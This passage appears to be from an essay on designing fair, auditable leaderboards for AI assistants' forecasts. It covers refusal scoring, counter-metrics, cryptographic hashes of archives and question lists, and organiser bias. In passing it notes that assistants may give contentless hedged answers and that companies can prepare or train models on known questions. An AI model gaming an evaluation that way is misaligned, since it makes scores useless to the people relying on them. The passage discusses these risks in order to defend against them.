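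Counting refusals as 50% works well with the Brier score, because a calibrated assistant never expects to do worse than 0.25 by answering. But it also penalises an assistant for declining to name a suspect on the first night, even when silence is the responsible choice. To discourage boring but safe statements, Forethought suggests a "counter-metric", a second measure that tracks who makes interesting claims. For assistants, this could be the share of questions answered and the average distance of the answers from 50%. This should stay separate from the main score, or it would reward exaggeration. NewsGuard's audits suggest that outright refusals are now rare, so answers with little content may be the bigger problem.

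Forethought would also keep track of who deletes statements that have aged badly. With assistants, the organisers' saved answers already prevent this. On the day, the organisers can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the archive, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a word. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) is an example of a public record that lets readers search the forecasts of three AI companies, read their reasoning and see which questions later changed status. However, scoring only the first answer gives an assistant no credit for correcting itself. Organisers can ask again at fixed times and score each answer separately, but this multiplies the grading work.

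The organisers may also be tempted to cheat, or may favour convenient cases without noticing. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that even a perfect record means little if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise, so forecasters need to answer the same questions. Metaculus' *FutureEval* runs the major models with one fixed prompt on most of the site's open questions and scores them as those questions resolve. A ranking for disputed events could similarly include every incident that meets a published rule, such as any attack that kills at least ten people and that two governments blame on each other. Much of the money would then go on saving and grading answers about events that nobody ever investigates.

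Organisers also choose which systems to compare and how to count their answers. On Metaculus, a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points, so the tie depends on selecting the ten best bots. In Turtel and colleagues' main experiment, the Brier-trained model had the best Brier score when all five answers to each question counted, but the Beta(2,8) version came first when only one counted. Setting these choices beforehand stops organisers picking the version they like, but it makes an honest mistake in the plan harder to correct without arousing suspicion.

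Forethought expects parties with poor ratings to attack the ratings or set up rival ones, and recommends methods that outsiders can audit. But a company that knows the questions in advance can prepare its assistant for them. To keep the questions secret during the round and still allow an audit, organisers can publish only a cryptographic hash of the question list at the start, then release the list, answers and grades after the scoring. They then need to write new questions for the next round, because companies can train on the old ones.
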